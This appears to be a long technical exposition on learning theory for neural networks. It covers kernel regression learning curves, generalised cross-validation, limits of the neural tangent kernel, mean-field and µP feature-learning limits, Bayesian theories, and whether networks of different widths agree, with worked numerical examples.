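1. Solve for the positive number $\kappa$ (unrelated to the laziness criterion with the same letter):
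$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=n .$$
2. Compute the learnability of each component, $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$.
3. The expected squared error on new noisy labels is approximately
$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_iL_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\tau^2\Big).$$

Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the result for kernels and wide networks in 2020 and developed it further in 2021. The notation here follows James Simon and colleagues (2023). Karkada and colleagues cite a dozen papers from physics and statistics that derive essentially the same equations.

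Averaged over training sets, the prediction contains a fraction $L_i$ of component $i$. Components with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ are almost fully learned, and those with eigenvalues far below it are barely learned. By the equation in step 1, the learnabilities add up to $n-\delta/\kappa$, which is at most $n$. Without a ridge, they add up to exactly $n$, so for a given number of examples a kernel can learn some components better only by learning others less well. The term $(1-L_i)^2v_i^2$ is the squared error of the average prediction on component $i$, and the factor in front accounts for the variation between training sets. A component with eigenvalue zero contributes $v_i^2$, as if it were noise.

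### Worked examples

With 100 equal eigenvalues, $n=50$, no ridge and no noise, the learnabilities are equal and add up to 50, so each is 1/2. The factor in front is $50/(50-25)=2$ and the sum is a quarter of the target's power (its mean square), so half the power remains as error. The same result follows geometrically, because with Gaussian features, kernel regression projects the target onto a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, which on average keeps half of its squared length.

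Now take 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of 0.001, again with $n=50$ and no ridge or noise. The equation

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa}+\frac{0.99}{0.001+\kappa}=50$$

gives $\kappa\approx0.0236$. The strong components have $L\approx0.977$ and the weak ones $L\approx0.041$. The sum of the squares is about 11.2, so the factor is 1.29.

| Target of mean square one | Squared error of the average prediction | Test error |
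|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the strong components | 0.00053 | 0.0007 |
| Entirely on the weak components | 0.92 | 1.19 |

When the target lies in the weak components, kernel regression does worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. The regression still fits coefficients for the ten strong components, and the target acts as noise in that fit. More data eventually helps, and the error on the same target is 0.52 at $n=500$.

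The factor also shows how label noise can dominate the test error. With 40 equal eigenvalues, no ridge and $n=50$, the kernel learns every component completely, but the test error is $50/(50-40)=5$ times the noise variance. At $n=200$ it is 1.25 times. The error peaks near $n=40$. This is the double descent peak, where the error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples and then falls again. Lavie and colleagues demonstrate double descent with polynomial regression. Adding a ridge lowers the peak.

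### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the kernel doesn't depend on the training labels. It predicts squared error, not classification accuracy. The prediction is an average over training sets, and the error from a single small training set can differ considerably from it.

The derivation treats the eigenfunctions' values at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. Even under this assumption, the result is exact only in a limit where $n$ and the number of components in each range of eigenvalues grow in proportion. Real kernels do not satisfy these conditions, as Karkada and colleagues acknowledge, but numerical tests have repeatedly found small errors in the predictions at modest $n$.

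The Gaussian assumption fails, for example, when the inputs fall into 100 equally likely groups and the kernel treats inputs in the same group as identical and inputs in different groups as unrelated. This kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues, so the formula predicts an error of 0.50 at $n=50$ for a noise-free target of mean square one. But kernel regression predicts zero for any group with no training examples. A given group has none with probability $0.99^{50}$, so the average error is 0.61. At $n=200$ the formula predicts zero error, while the true error is 0.13. Data with many small, tight clusters may come close to this case.

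### Estimating eigenvalues and coefficients

In practice, one computes the eigenvalues $\ell_k$ and eigenvectors $u_k$ of the kernel matrix on $M$ labelled inputs, then estimates $\lambda_k$ as $\ell_k/M$ and $v_k$ as $u_k\cdot y/\sqrt M$. Both estimates are biased in ways that affect the predicted error.

Label noise inflates the coefficients. If the labels are pure noise of variance one, each squared coefficient averages $1/M$ instead of zero. With $M=10{,}000$, the leading 1,000 components then seem to hold 10 per cent of the label variance, which the formula counts as signal the kernel can learn.

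The small eigenvalues cause a larger error, because the sample has only $M$ eigenvalues. If there is no ridge and the estimates are used to predict the error at $n=M$, the $M$ learnabilities must add up to $M$, so each equals 1. The $M$ eigenvectors also fit every label exactly, including the noise, so the predicted test error is zero whatever the data. Karkada and colleagues used a matrix of 25,000 inputs and found that the predictions became less accurate as the training-set size neared 25,000. The matrix used for the estimates should therefore be much larger than the largest $n$ of interest.

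Together, the small eigenvalues can act as a substantial ridge, so they can't simply be discarded. When $\lambda_i$ is far below $\kappa$, the term $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ is nearly $\lambda_i/\kappa$, which has the same form as $\delta/\kappa$. Karkada and colleagues therefore add the sum of the discarded eigenvalues to the ridge. This sum is easy to compute as the average of $K(x,x)$ minus the sum of the retained eigenvalues. In the example with 990 weak components, replacing them with a ridge of 0.99 gives $\kappa\approx0.0246$ instead of 0.0236. The target's power in the discarded components must also be added to $\tau^2$.

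### Estimating the error without the spectrum

For a training set one already has, it is possible to avoid the eigenvalues and coefficients altogether. The same theory predicts that the training error is $(\delta/n\kappa)^2$ times the test error. With $c=(K+\delta I)^{-1}y$, the training residuals have the same size as $\delta c$, and $1/\operatorname{tr}(K+\delta I)^{-1}$ estimates $\kappa$. Substituting both gives

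$$\widehat E=\frac{n\,\|c\|^2}{\big[\operatorname{tr}\,(K+\delta I)^{-1}\big]^2}.$$

Arthur Jacot and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as the kernel alignment risk estimator. It coincides with generalised cross-validation, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. In kernel ridge regression, the error on example $i$ after fitting all the others is exactly $c_i$ divided by the $i$-th diagonal entry of $(K+\delta I)^{-1}$, so it can be computed without refitting. Generalised cross-validation replaces the individual diagonal entries with their mean. For two training points with target 1, self-similarity 1 and mutual similarity 0.5, fitting either point alone predicts 0.5 for the other. The squared error is 0.25, which matches the estimator's value.

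Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 that generalised cross-validation accurately predicts the test error of kernel regression on real images, with kernels taken from large networks such as ResNet-50. They also proved that this estimate converges to the test error when the kernel matrix satisfies a particular law from random matrix theory, which is a weaker requirement than Gaussian eigenfunctions.

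The estimator applies only to the current $n$, so extrapolating to a larger training set still requires the spectrum. It also assumes the examples are independent. If the training set contains several augmented copies of each image, leaving out one copy removes almost no information, so the estimate is too low.

### Predicting learning curves from the data's covariance

Karkada and colleagues avoid the kernel matrix differently, by deriving approximate eigenvalues and Hermite polynomial eigenfunctions from the data's covariance and the kernel's Taylor series. They then only need to measure how much of the target lies along each polynomial.

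Karkada and colleagues evaluated 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled examples. Projecting the labels onto each polynomial separately would be enough on Gaussian data, where the polynomials are orthogonal. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so separate projections count the shared part more than once. The researchers therefore orthogonalised the polynomials in order of increasing degree before projecting the labels. A faster method that subtracted one projection at a time worked for targets spread over many polynomials, but it often gave badly wrong predicted error curves for real labels, which concentrate on a few.

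The predicted curves matched kernel regression well for Gaussian and Laplace kernels on tasks such as telling vehicles from animals or odd house numbers from even ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet images, the method also predicted how many examples the kernel needed to bring the error down to 0.5, including the constant factor. Assuming that the inputs vary equally in every direction gave clearly wrong curves, so the predictions depend heavily on the inputs' covariance.

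The evidence for neural tangent kernels is narrower. Karkada and colleagues tested the ReLU NTK's learning curves using synthetic targets and inputs they had partly whitened and scaled to unit length. They found the approximation especially sensitive to the data's effective dimension, $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, where $\gamma_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. For the Laplace kernel, an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough. Unprocessed images from CIFAR-5m, a large set of generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, have an effective dimension of only about 9.

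The method's advantage is that the same coefficients work for every rotation-invariant kernel and show which polynomials make a task hard. It does not reduce the number of labels needed, because someone with 80,000 labelled examples could run kernel regression on subsets of them to measure the test error directly.

### Testing the formula and testing the kernel

Predicting a network's test error from the kernel's spectrum involves two approximations. The formula approximates the error of kernel regression, and kernel regression approximates the network. Testing them separately requires the predicted error, the measured error of kernel regression and the measured error of the network. If these were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, the prediction would match the network exactly, but only because two errors of 0.05 cancelled. For the fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues, the kernel reached 58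 per cent accuracy and a single network 46 per cent, so even a perfect prediction of the kernel's accuracy would have been 12 percentage points too high for the network.

Part of that gap comes from the network's random initial function, which the formula can include. Because a wide network fits $y-f_0$ by kernel regression, its error is that of kernel regression on the target $f_*-f_0$. Averaging over initial weights therefore adds the variance of $f_0$'s coefficient along $\varphi_i$ to each $v_i^2$. The NNGP kernel determines this variance. Without this correction, the formula applies to an ensemble or to a network with its initial function subtracted.

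Even when the kernel mispredicts test error, it may still rank tasks correctly by difficulty. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that, on a diverse set of tasks, a target's alignment with the initial NTK is a good measure of its relative difficulty for deep networks. Such a ranking is enough to predict which of two labellings will be harder to learn, but not how much data either needs.

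### How the error falls with more data

Learning curves may cross, so a comparison at a single training-set size can depend on the size chosen. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared the slopes of the curves. They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and fitted a power of $n$ to its classification error. To keep the comparison fair, they used the NTK parameterisation and squared loss, and trained the network and its kernels with the same optimiser settings and early stopping.

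| Predictor | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Limiting NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Initial NTK | 0.185 | 42 times |
| NTK of a network trained on 64,000 examples | 0.097 | about 1,300 times |
| NTK of a network trained on 16,000 examples | 0.103 | about 840 times |

The network's advantage over its initial kernels therefore grows with the dataset. The network's exponent stayed above the limiting kernel's when Vyas and colleagues switched to full-batch gradient descent, removed momentum or dropped early stopping. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the exponent to 0.262, and tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, so the learning rate explains some of the gap but not all. The exponent was nearly the same for networks with 16 channels (0.276) and 1,024 channels (0.279).

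The infinite-width theorems fix the training set and then widen the network, whereas an exponent describes what happens as the training set grows at a fixed width, so these results do not contradict the theorems. Vyas and colleagues widened a network while holding its training set at 4,000 examples. Its error first fell and then rose towards that of the limiting kernel, while the error of the initial NTK approached the same value from above. During the rise, widening the network made the fixed-kernel approximation more accurate but the network worse. The effect was stronger in a five-layer network with up to 4,096 channels, trained on 1,000 images of house numbers.

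Vyas and colleagues claim only that such settings exist, and their main evidence comes from two binary image tasks. That is still enough reason not to extrapolate a convolutional network's learning curve from its initial kernel without a check. One check is to train the real network on, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples and compare the slope of its learning curve with the kernel's.

Vyas and colleagues also followed the kernel during training on 64,000 examples by extracting it at different steps and refitting it to the whole training set. For about half an epoch, the refitted kernel's error hardly changed and the network behaved like its initial NTK. The error then fell as a power law until the network had nearly fitted its training data. Fort and colleagues had described rapid kernel change in the first few epochs followed by a slow phase. A power law plotted on ordinary axes looks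 much like this pattern, so Vyas and colleagues consider the measurements compatible, but they see no separate slow phase.

### How feature learning can change the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) gives a model in which a changing kernel improves a scaling-law exponent. The model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK, which training can strengthen or weaken. The eigenvalues fall as $k^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and the target's power beyond component $k$ falls as $k^{-ab}$. When $b$ is small, the target is hard to learn because much of its power is on components with small eigenvalues.

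With a fixed kernel, the network has learned the components with $\lambda_k>1/t$ by time $t$. These are the first $t^{1/a}$, so the remaining error is of order $t^{-b}$. When the kernel can change, Bordelon and colleagues find

$$E\sim t^{-2b/(1+b)}\quad\text{for } b<1,$$

and the same exponent as before for $b>1$. At $b=0.5$ the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as long instead of 100 times. For very small $b$ it almost doubles.

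A rough argument explains why only hard targets benefit. In the two-layer model with one training input, once the kernel has grown well beyond its initial value, its size is proportional to the output. Suppose the kernel here grows in proportion to the norm of the function learned so far, $\big(\sum v_k^2/\lambda_k\big)^{1/2}$, summed over the learned components. If $b<1$, this norm scales as $k^{a(1-b)/2}$ after $k$ components and grows without limit, so each new component is learned faster than its initial eigenvalue implies. Setting $k^{-a}\,k^{a(1-b)/2}\,t=1$ and substituting the resulting $k$ into $k^{-ab}$ gives the exponent $2b/(1+b)$. If $b>1$, the norm is finite, so the kernel grows only by a constant factor and the exponent stays the same.

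The improved exponent applies to training time, and the model's main results assume fresh examples at every step, which makes the amount of data proportional to training time. Vyas and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on fixed datasets and measured classification error, so the theory makes their result less surprising but does not predict the value 0.307. Researchers can apply the theory by estimating $b$ from the initial kernel, since a value above 1 suggests that feature learning will change the constant but not the slope. Bordelon and colleagues report that predictions from initial kernel spectra often captured the test loss of nonlinear networks that learn features.

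*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear shallow networks, across different amounts of data and regularisation. Simon and colleagues still count predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

### Bounds from the trained network's gradients

Another approach starts from the trained network's own gradients. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study networks trained on squared loss with a weight penalty $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Let $G$ be the average of $g_ig_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the parameter gradient of the output on training input $i$ at the trained weights. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised loss. Their measure of complexity is the effective dimension

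$$D=\operatorname{tr}\big[(H^{-1}G)^2\big].$$

For a model linear in its parameters, $D=\sum_j[\mu_j/(\mu_j+\omega)]^2$. Here $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, which equal those of the trained NTK matrix divided by $n$. This is the sum of squared learnabilities from the learning-curve formula, with $\omega$ in place of $\kappa$. For a nonlinear network, $H$ also contains a curvature term, which is small when the residuals are small.

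With Gaussian label noise of variance $\tau^2$, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8R\,\bar D\,\tau^2}{n}}+\frac{2\bar D\,\tau^2}{n},$$

where $R$ is the expected training loss, $\bar D$ is the expected effective dimension and losses are half the mean squared error. For $n=1{,}000$, $\tau^2=0.1$, $R=0.05$ and $\bar D=10$, the bound is 0.022, a useful number next to a training loss of 0.05. It is not tight, however. In a linear model that fits ten directions almost completely, the exact gap is $10\,\tau^2/n=0.001$.

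The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, and $D$ can be small in a large network. If the training gradients fall into 20 clusters of radius $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon^2=\omega$ and negligible curvature, then $D$ is at most 21. Kharel and colleagues found experimentally that the effective dimension of the gradients was much lower after training than at initialisation, and that estimates based on the bound tracked the observed gaps. They also stress that ReLU networks used few activation patterns on the training data compared with their 51,712 parameters. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because 2,048 inputs can produce at most 2,048 patterns.

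The "test" loss here uses the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels, so the bound does not directly apply to new inputs. The bound also requires a well-behaved local minimum of the penalised loss, and predictions that respond to small changes in the labels as the local curvature implies. The main theorem does not cover early stopping or cross-entropy, although Kharel and colleagues sketch an extension to other smooth losses.

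### What is lost when a prediction needs the trained weights

A calculation from the initial kernel can guide the choice of architecture or dataset size before training. A calculation that needs the trained weights is available only after training, when a held-out set can measure the test error directly and with fewer assumptions. Quantities such as $D$ are more useful for explaining why one trained network generalises better than another.

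The trained NTK also depends on the training labels, which violates the assumptions of the learning-curve formula and of generalised cross-validation. Suppose the 100 training labels $y$ are coin flips of $\pm1$, and training turns an identity kernel matrix into $I+0.1\,yy^\top$. Generalised cross-validation without a ridge then estimates a test error of 0.008, although no predictor can have an error below 1 on new coin flips. Fitting the trained kernel to labelled examples that the network has not seen avoids this problem. Kharel and colleagues do not face it, because their proof bounds how much the trained predictions change when one label changes.

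A kernel computed from weights trained at one dataset size does not predict the network's learning curve at other sizes either. Vyas and colleagues found that the NTK of a network trained on $n$ examples, refitted to those examples, had nearly the same test error as the network. But when they held the kernel fixed and varied only the number of examples used to fit it, test error fell with an exponent of about 0.1, compared with 0.307 for the network. The kernel after 64,000 examples was more accurate than the one after 16,000, despite its slightly lower exponent, probably because it already contained more information from the labels. Reproducing the network's exponent would require training a new network at every dataset size, and those networks' test errors already give the curve.

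## Using a feature-learning limit when the kernel changes

When a network's kernel changes during training, an infinite-width limit can still simplify the analysis if it preserves feature learning, as the mean-field and µP limits do. These limits give equations for how the neurons, or the kernels of each layer, change together with the training error. One usually has to solve these equations numerically. Unlike the fixed-kernel limit, neither limit gives a kernel that one can compute before training.

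### A network as a distribution of neurons

Under mean-field scaling, a network with one hidden layer outputs an average over its neurons. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the density $p(a,w)$ of neurons with output weight $a$ and input weights $w$ describes the network completely. As the width $N$ grows, the average becomes an integral,

$$f(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,p(a,w)\,da\,dw .$$

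Three groups published the equation that moves this density in 2018: Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen; Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach; and Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden. Take gradient flow on squared loss, with the learning rate multiplied by $N$ and residuals $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$. Each neuron then moves downhill on the potential

$$\Psi(a,w)=\sum_i r_i\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i).$$

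The neurons influence one another only through the residuals, which depend on the whole population. Since training neither creates nor destroys neurons, the density follows

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\Psi).$$

The NTK is an average over the neurons, so it changes as they move.

For example, take the linear model with one training input $x=1$ and target $y$. If the weights start as independent standard normal draws, the neurons form a round cloud in the $(a,w)$ plane. Every neuron follows $da/dt=-r\,w$ and $dw/dt=-r\,a$, so for a positive target, training stretches the cloud along the line $a=w$ and squeezes it along $a=-w$. The variances in these two directions start at 1 and become $v$ and $1/v$, the output is $(v-1/v)/2$, and the kernel is $v+1/v$. Fitting $y=1$ requires $v=1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. The kernel then grows by 41 per cent, as in the earlier calculation,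 and the correlation between a neuron's input and output weights rises from 0 to 0.71. At width 100, the final kernel varies by about 5 per cent between seeds because the initial weights are random.

The simplest way to solve the equation numerically is to sample many neurons and move each one downhill on $\Psi$. This is the same as training a very wide network, so the limit saves no computation for one hidden layer, though it is still useful for analysis.

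### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The output is linear in the density $p$, so the squared loss is convex in $p$ and every local minimum is global. Gradient flow on the weights can still converge to a point that is not a global minimum, because it moves neurons continuously and cannot place new ones where they would reduce the loss. Chizat and Bach proved that if the neurons initially cover all directions, the activation function meets certain regularity conditions, and the flow converges, then it converges to a global minimum.

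The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no network of ordinary width meets the coverage condition in high dimensions. With 100 inputs, the chance that a random neuron points within 60 degrees of a given direction is about one in 20 million. Finite networks may still train well, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Adding noise to the weights gives a rate. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review results on gradient flow with Gaussian noise of temperature $T$. This process minimises $F(p)=L(p)+T\int p\log p$, where the loss $L$ includes weight decay. Under convexity and regularity assumptions,

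$$F(p_t)-F(p^*)\le e^{-2cTt}\,\big(F(p_0)-F(p^*)\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the minimiser. The constant $c$ measures how fast noisy descent would reach equilibrium if the potential stood still.

The rate can be extremely slow. Standard estimates of $c$ contain a factor $e^{-R/T}$, where $R$ is the range of the data-dependent part of the potential. With $R=1$ and $T=0.05$, the factor is about $2\times10^{-9}$. A higher temperature improves the guarantee, but the entropy term then spreads the neurons out and the final network fits the data less well. Huang and Deng also stress that this noise is added by hand. Minibatch noise depends on the data and the current weights, so the theorem does not cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

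For noisy training, the distance between a network's $N$ neurons and the limit, measured by relative entropy per neuron, stays of order $1/N$ after the initial transient. Without noise, the standard bounds hold for a fixed training time and can grow exponentially with it. When the training set is fixed, all these results concern only the training loss.

### Deep networks: kernels that evolve together

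In a deeper network, a neuron in the second hidden layer has $N$ input weights, so a density over its weights would need infinitely many dimensions. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 dynamical mean-field theory instead tracks each neuron's values on the $n$ training inputs.

Take a µP network with $L$ hidden layers, and divide its output by a constant $\gamma_0$ that sets the strength of feature learning. In terms of the output scale $\alpha$ on top of the NTK rule, $\gamma_0=1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$, so $\gamma_0\to0$ is the lazy limit. Let $h_i^\ell(t)$ be the input to a typical neuron in layer $\ell$ on training example $i$, and let $g_i^\ell(t)$ be the suitably scaled gradient of the network's output with respect to $h_i^\ell$. Each layer has one kernel for activations and one for gradients,

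$$\Phi^\ell_{ij}(t,t')=\big\langle\sigma(h_i^\ell(t))\,\sigma(h_j^\ell(t'))\big\rangle,\qquad G^\ell_{ij}(t,t')=\big\langle g_i^\ell(t)\,g_j^\ell(t')\big\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over the neurons of the layer. With $\Phi^0$ the kernel of the inputs and $G^{L+1}=1$, the NTK combines them as

$$K_{ij}(t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}_{ij}(t,t)\,\Phi^{\ell}_{ij}(t,t),$$

and the residuals follow $dr/dt=-K(t)\,r$ as always. A neuron's input evolves as

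$$h_i^\ell(t)=\xi_i^\ell(t)-\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_j r_j(t')\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{ij}(t,t')\,g_j^\ell(t')\,dt'.$$

The integral adds up all past gradient steps. A step on example $j$ changes the weight matrix by the outer product of the gradient signals $g_j$ and the activations in the layer below. When the matrix later acts on example $i$, this change adds to each neuron's input that neuron's $g_j$ multiplied by $\Phi^{\ell-1}_{ij}$, the inner product of the activations for examples $i$ and $j$.

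The term $\xi$ comes from the initial weights and is Gaussian with covariance $\Phi^{\ell-1}$. In deep networks it also has a correction, because the forward and backward passes use the same initial matrix. The variable $g$ follows a matching equation with activations and gradients exchanged. At $\gamma_0=0$ the integral vanishes, both kernels stay at their initial values, and $K$ is the limiting NTK.

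The equations are circular, because the kernels determine how the neurons move and the neurons determine the kernels. One solves them by iteration:

1. Guess the kernels at all pairs of times, for example by using their lazy values.
2. Draw a large sample of random neurons and run the equations for each of them.
3. Average over the sample to get new kernels.
4. Repeat until the kernels stop changing.

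This takes far more computation than a fixed kernel. With 300 training inputs and 100 time steps, a kernel over all pairs of inputs and times has 30,000 rows and fills 7.2 gigabytes in double precision, while the limiting NTK fills 0.7 megabytes. Drawing $\xi$ by factorising such a matrix takes about $9\times10^{12}$ multiplications for each layer and iteration, roughly 30 times as many as training a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of width 1,000 for 100 steps on the same images. Training one particular network therefore takes less computation than using the limit to predict what it will do.

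### When the trained network is still a kernel predictor

In general, the output of a feature-learning network depends on the whole history of its kernel. Weight decay removes this dependence if training runs to a stationary point. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$, so that weight decay $\omega$ acts like a ridge of $D\omega$, as in the grokking theory of Pracher and colleagues. With $K_\infty$ the NTK at the final weights, setting the rate of change of the outputs to zero then gives

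$$f(x)=K_\infty(x,X)\,\big[K_\infty(X,X)+D\omega I\big]^{-1}y ,$$

which is kernel ridge regression with the trained kernel. In the linear model with $D=2$, $y=2$ and $\omega=0.01$, training under mean-field scaling ends at $f=1.99$ and $K_\infty=3.98$, and the formula returns $2\times3.98/4.00=1.99$.

The formula holds at any width, so when a finite network agrees with regression on its own final NTK, this shows that training has converged but is little evidence about infinite width. The infinite-width theory makes it possible to compute $K_\infty$ without training the network. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, obtain $K_\infty$ from the late-time solution of the dynamical equations, where weight decay has erased the random initial terms, and call it the adaptive neural tangent kernel.

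They tested it on networks with one hidden layer of width 5,000, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. With 300 images and weight decay, regression with the adaptive kernel matched the network's predictions on test images. Without weight decay it did not, because the trained network kept part of its random initial function. The theoretical test losses also followed those of the trained networks as the training set grew. For a small convolutional network, with filters of size 8 that moved 8 pixels at a time, the theory closely matched networks of width 1,028.

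An adaptive kernel is not always more accurate than the NNGP kernel. On aeroplanes and cars at $\gamma_0=0.3$, the adaptive kernels had a lower test loss given enough data, but the NNGP kernel did better over a range of small training sets, which Lauditi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The requirement that training reach a stationary point is also hard to meet, because many runs stop well before the roughly $1/(\eta\omega)$ steps that weight decay needs.

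### Bayesian theories of feature learning

Training with added noise until the weights reach equilibrium samples from a Bayesian posterior. In the usual wide limit the data cannot change the features, because a fixed number of examples has to compete with a prior over $N$ neurons. Lauditi and colleagues multiply the loss by $\gamma_0^2N$, as µP does, so that the data and the prior have comparable influence on each neuron. At inverse temperature $\beta$, and with prior strength $\lambda_L$ on the output weights, the mean prediction becomes

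$$f(x)=\Phi^L(x,X)\,\big[\Phi^L(X,X)+(\lambda_L/\beta)\,I\big]^{-1}y .$$

Here $\Phi^L$ is the activation kernel of the last hidden layer after training. Solving a min-max problem over the kernels of all the layers gives $\Phi^L$ without tracking the training dynamics.

For linear networks the problem reduces to algebra. If the training inputs are white and the target has length one, only the kernel's component along the target changes. In layer $\ell$, without observation noise and with unit prior strengths, that component equals

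$$c_\ell=\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_0^2}{c_L}\Big)^{\ell}.$$

With two hidden layers and $\gamma_0=1$, it grows from 1 to 1.47 in the first layer and 2.15 in the second, so the last layer adapts most. For large $\gamma_0$, the last layer's component scales as $\gamma_0^{2L/(L+1)}$, the same exponent we got for the growth of the NTK by counting weight factors. Simulated linear networks with eight hidden layers and a width of about 1,000 had kernels close to the predicted ones.

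The evidence is weaker for deep nonlinear networks. Lauditi and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that its kernels matched a solution of their equations. But they started the solver from the network's trained kernels with some noise added. The match shows that those kernels are a stable solution, but not whether the solver would have found them without the trained network.

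Other Bayesian theories let the number of examples $n$ and the width grow in proportion. Helias and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In one, training only rescales the NNGP kernel, and in the other, the kernel can also change shape. A linear network $f(x)=a\cdot Wx/\sqrt N$ shows how the rescaling arises. For a given output vector $a$, the random matrix $W$ makes $f$ a Gaussian process with covariance $Q\,x\cdot x'$, where $Q=|a|^2/N$ is close to 1 before training. Let $K_0$ be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. After conditioning on noise-free targets, the most probable $Q$ in a large network solves

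$$Q^2-\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)Q-\frac{y^\top K_0^{-1}y}{N}=0 .$$

With half as many examples as neurons, and targets twice as large as expected under the prior, $Q$ is 1.69. The predictive variance therefore rises by 69 per cent, but the mean prediction stays the same because $Q$ cancels in regression without a ridge. When $n/N$ is tiny, $Q$ approaches 1 and the ordinary NNGP result applies.

Lauditi and colleagues note that several proportional theories likewise leave the mean prediction at its lazy value and change only the variance. The mean predictions of their own µP networks differed from the lazy ones. These findings are compatible because they concern different output scalings and different orders of limits. Choosing between the theories for a real network is harder. A network of width 1,000 trained on 50,000 images has $n/N=50$, far from the assumption of fixed $n$ and infinite $N$.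 The Bayesian theories also describe only the equilibrium, so they cannot be used to study curricula or early stopping.

A limit with infinitely many neurons might learn functions that no network of reasonable size can. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, rule this out for one class of models. They consider targets on $d$ binary inputs and measure a target's complexity by

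$$s=-\frac1N\log\Pr(\text{error}\le\varepsilon),$$

where the probability is that of a random network drawn from the prior, and $N$ goes to infinity. For fixed depth, and up to polynomial factors, the following are equivalent: the infinite-width posterior learns the target from a number of examples polynomial in $d$; a posterior at polynomial width does so; a network of polynomial width can compute the target accurately; and $s$ is polynomial in $d$. Part of the proof selects polynomially many neurons from the infinite network and reproduces its output at every input.

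Fixed kernels lack this property, because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn some parity functions that small networks can compute. The theorem requires a bounded activation function, so it does not cover ReLU networks. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds the posterior or that the polynomials are small enough for the result to matter in practice.

### Do trained networks of different widths agree?

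If real networks are close to a feature-learning limit, widening them further should change little. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this under µP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, mostly with fresh data at every step. They used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the limit.

| Task | Network | Width at which loss curves nearly agree | Length of training |
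|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet | 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet | ResNet | about 512 | four passes with heavy augmentation |
| Wikitext-103 | Transformer | about 4,000 | one pass |

Vyas and colleagues also compared the outputs on individual held-out images and words. As width increased, the root-mean-square distance to the widest network shrank steadily, as did the differences between activation kernels and, in transformers, between attention matrices. In the ResNets, the distribution of neuron inputs became clearly non-Gaussian during training but looked the same at different widths. On CIFAR-5m, networks of different widths shared small fluctuations in the loss early in training, caused by particular minibatches. NTK parameterisation did not produce this consistency across widths.

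The agreement broke down in several settings:

- On ImageNet and language data, narrower networks fell behind as training went on, so the width required for agreement grows with training time.
- Averaging many narrow networks did not reproduce one wide network. The remaining gap was larger on harder tasks.
- With repeated passes over 200,000 CIFAR-5m images, training losses still differed between the largest widths, although test performance converged.
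- With 50,000 images and half the labels noisy, some ensembles of narrower networks had lower test error than ensembles of wider ones.

To find out why averaging falls short, Vyas and colleagues studied lazy three-layer networks that learned a quadratic polynomial. The eigenvalues of the averaged NTK were almost the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, so these networks learned the target more slowly. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m ResNets showed the same pattern.

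Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fitted the form $CN^{-b}+D$, with a different exponent $b$ for each task. A formula with three free constants can easily fit losses measured at only a few widths, so this is only modest evidence that the loss converges to a limit $D$. The exponents clearly differed from 1, which counts against using a $1/N$ correction for long runs.

### Replacing a wide network with a narrower one

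These results support studying a narrow µP network in place of a wide one during the part of training when their outputs agree. To check the agreement, one can train networks of width $N/2$ and $N$ on the same data in the same order and compare their outputs on held-out examples at each checkpoint.

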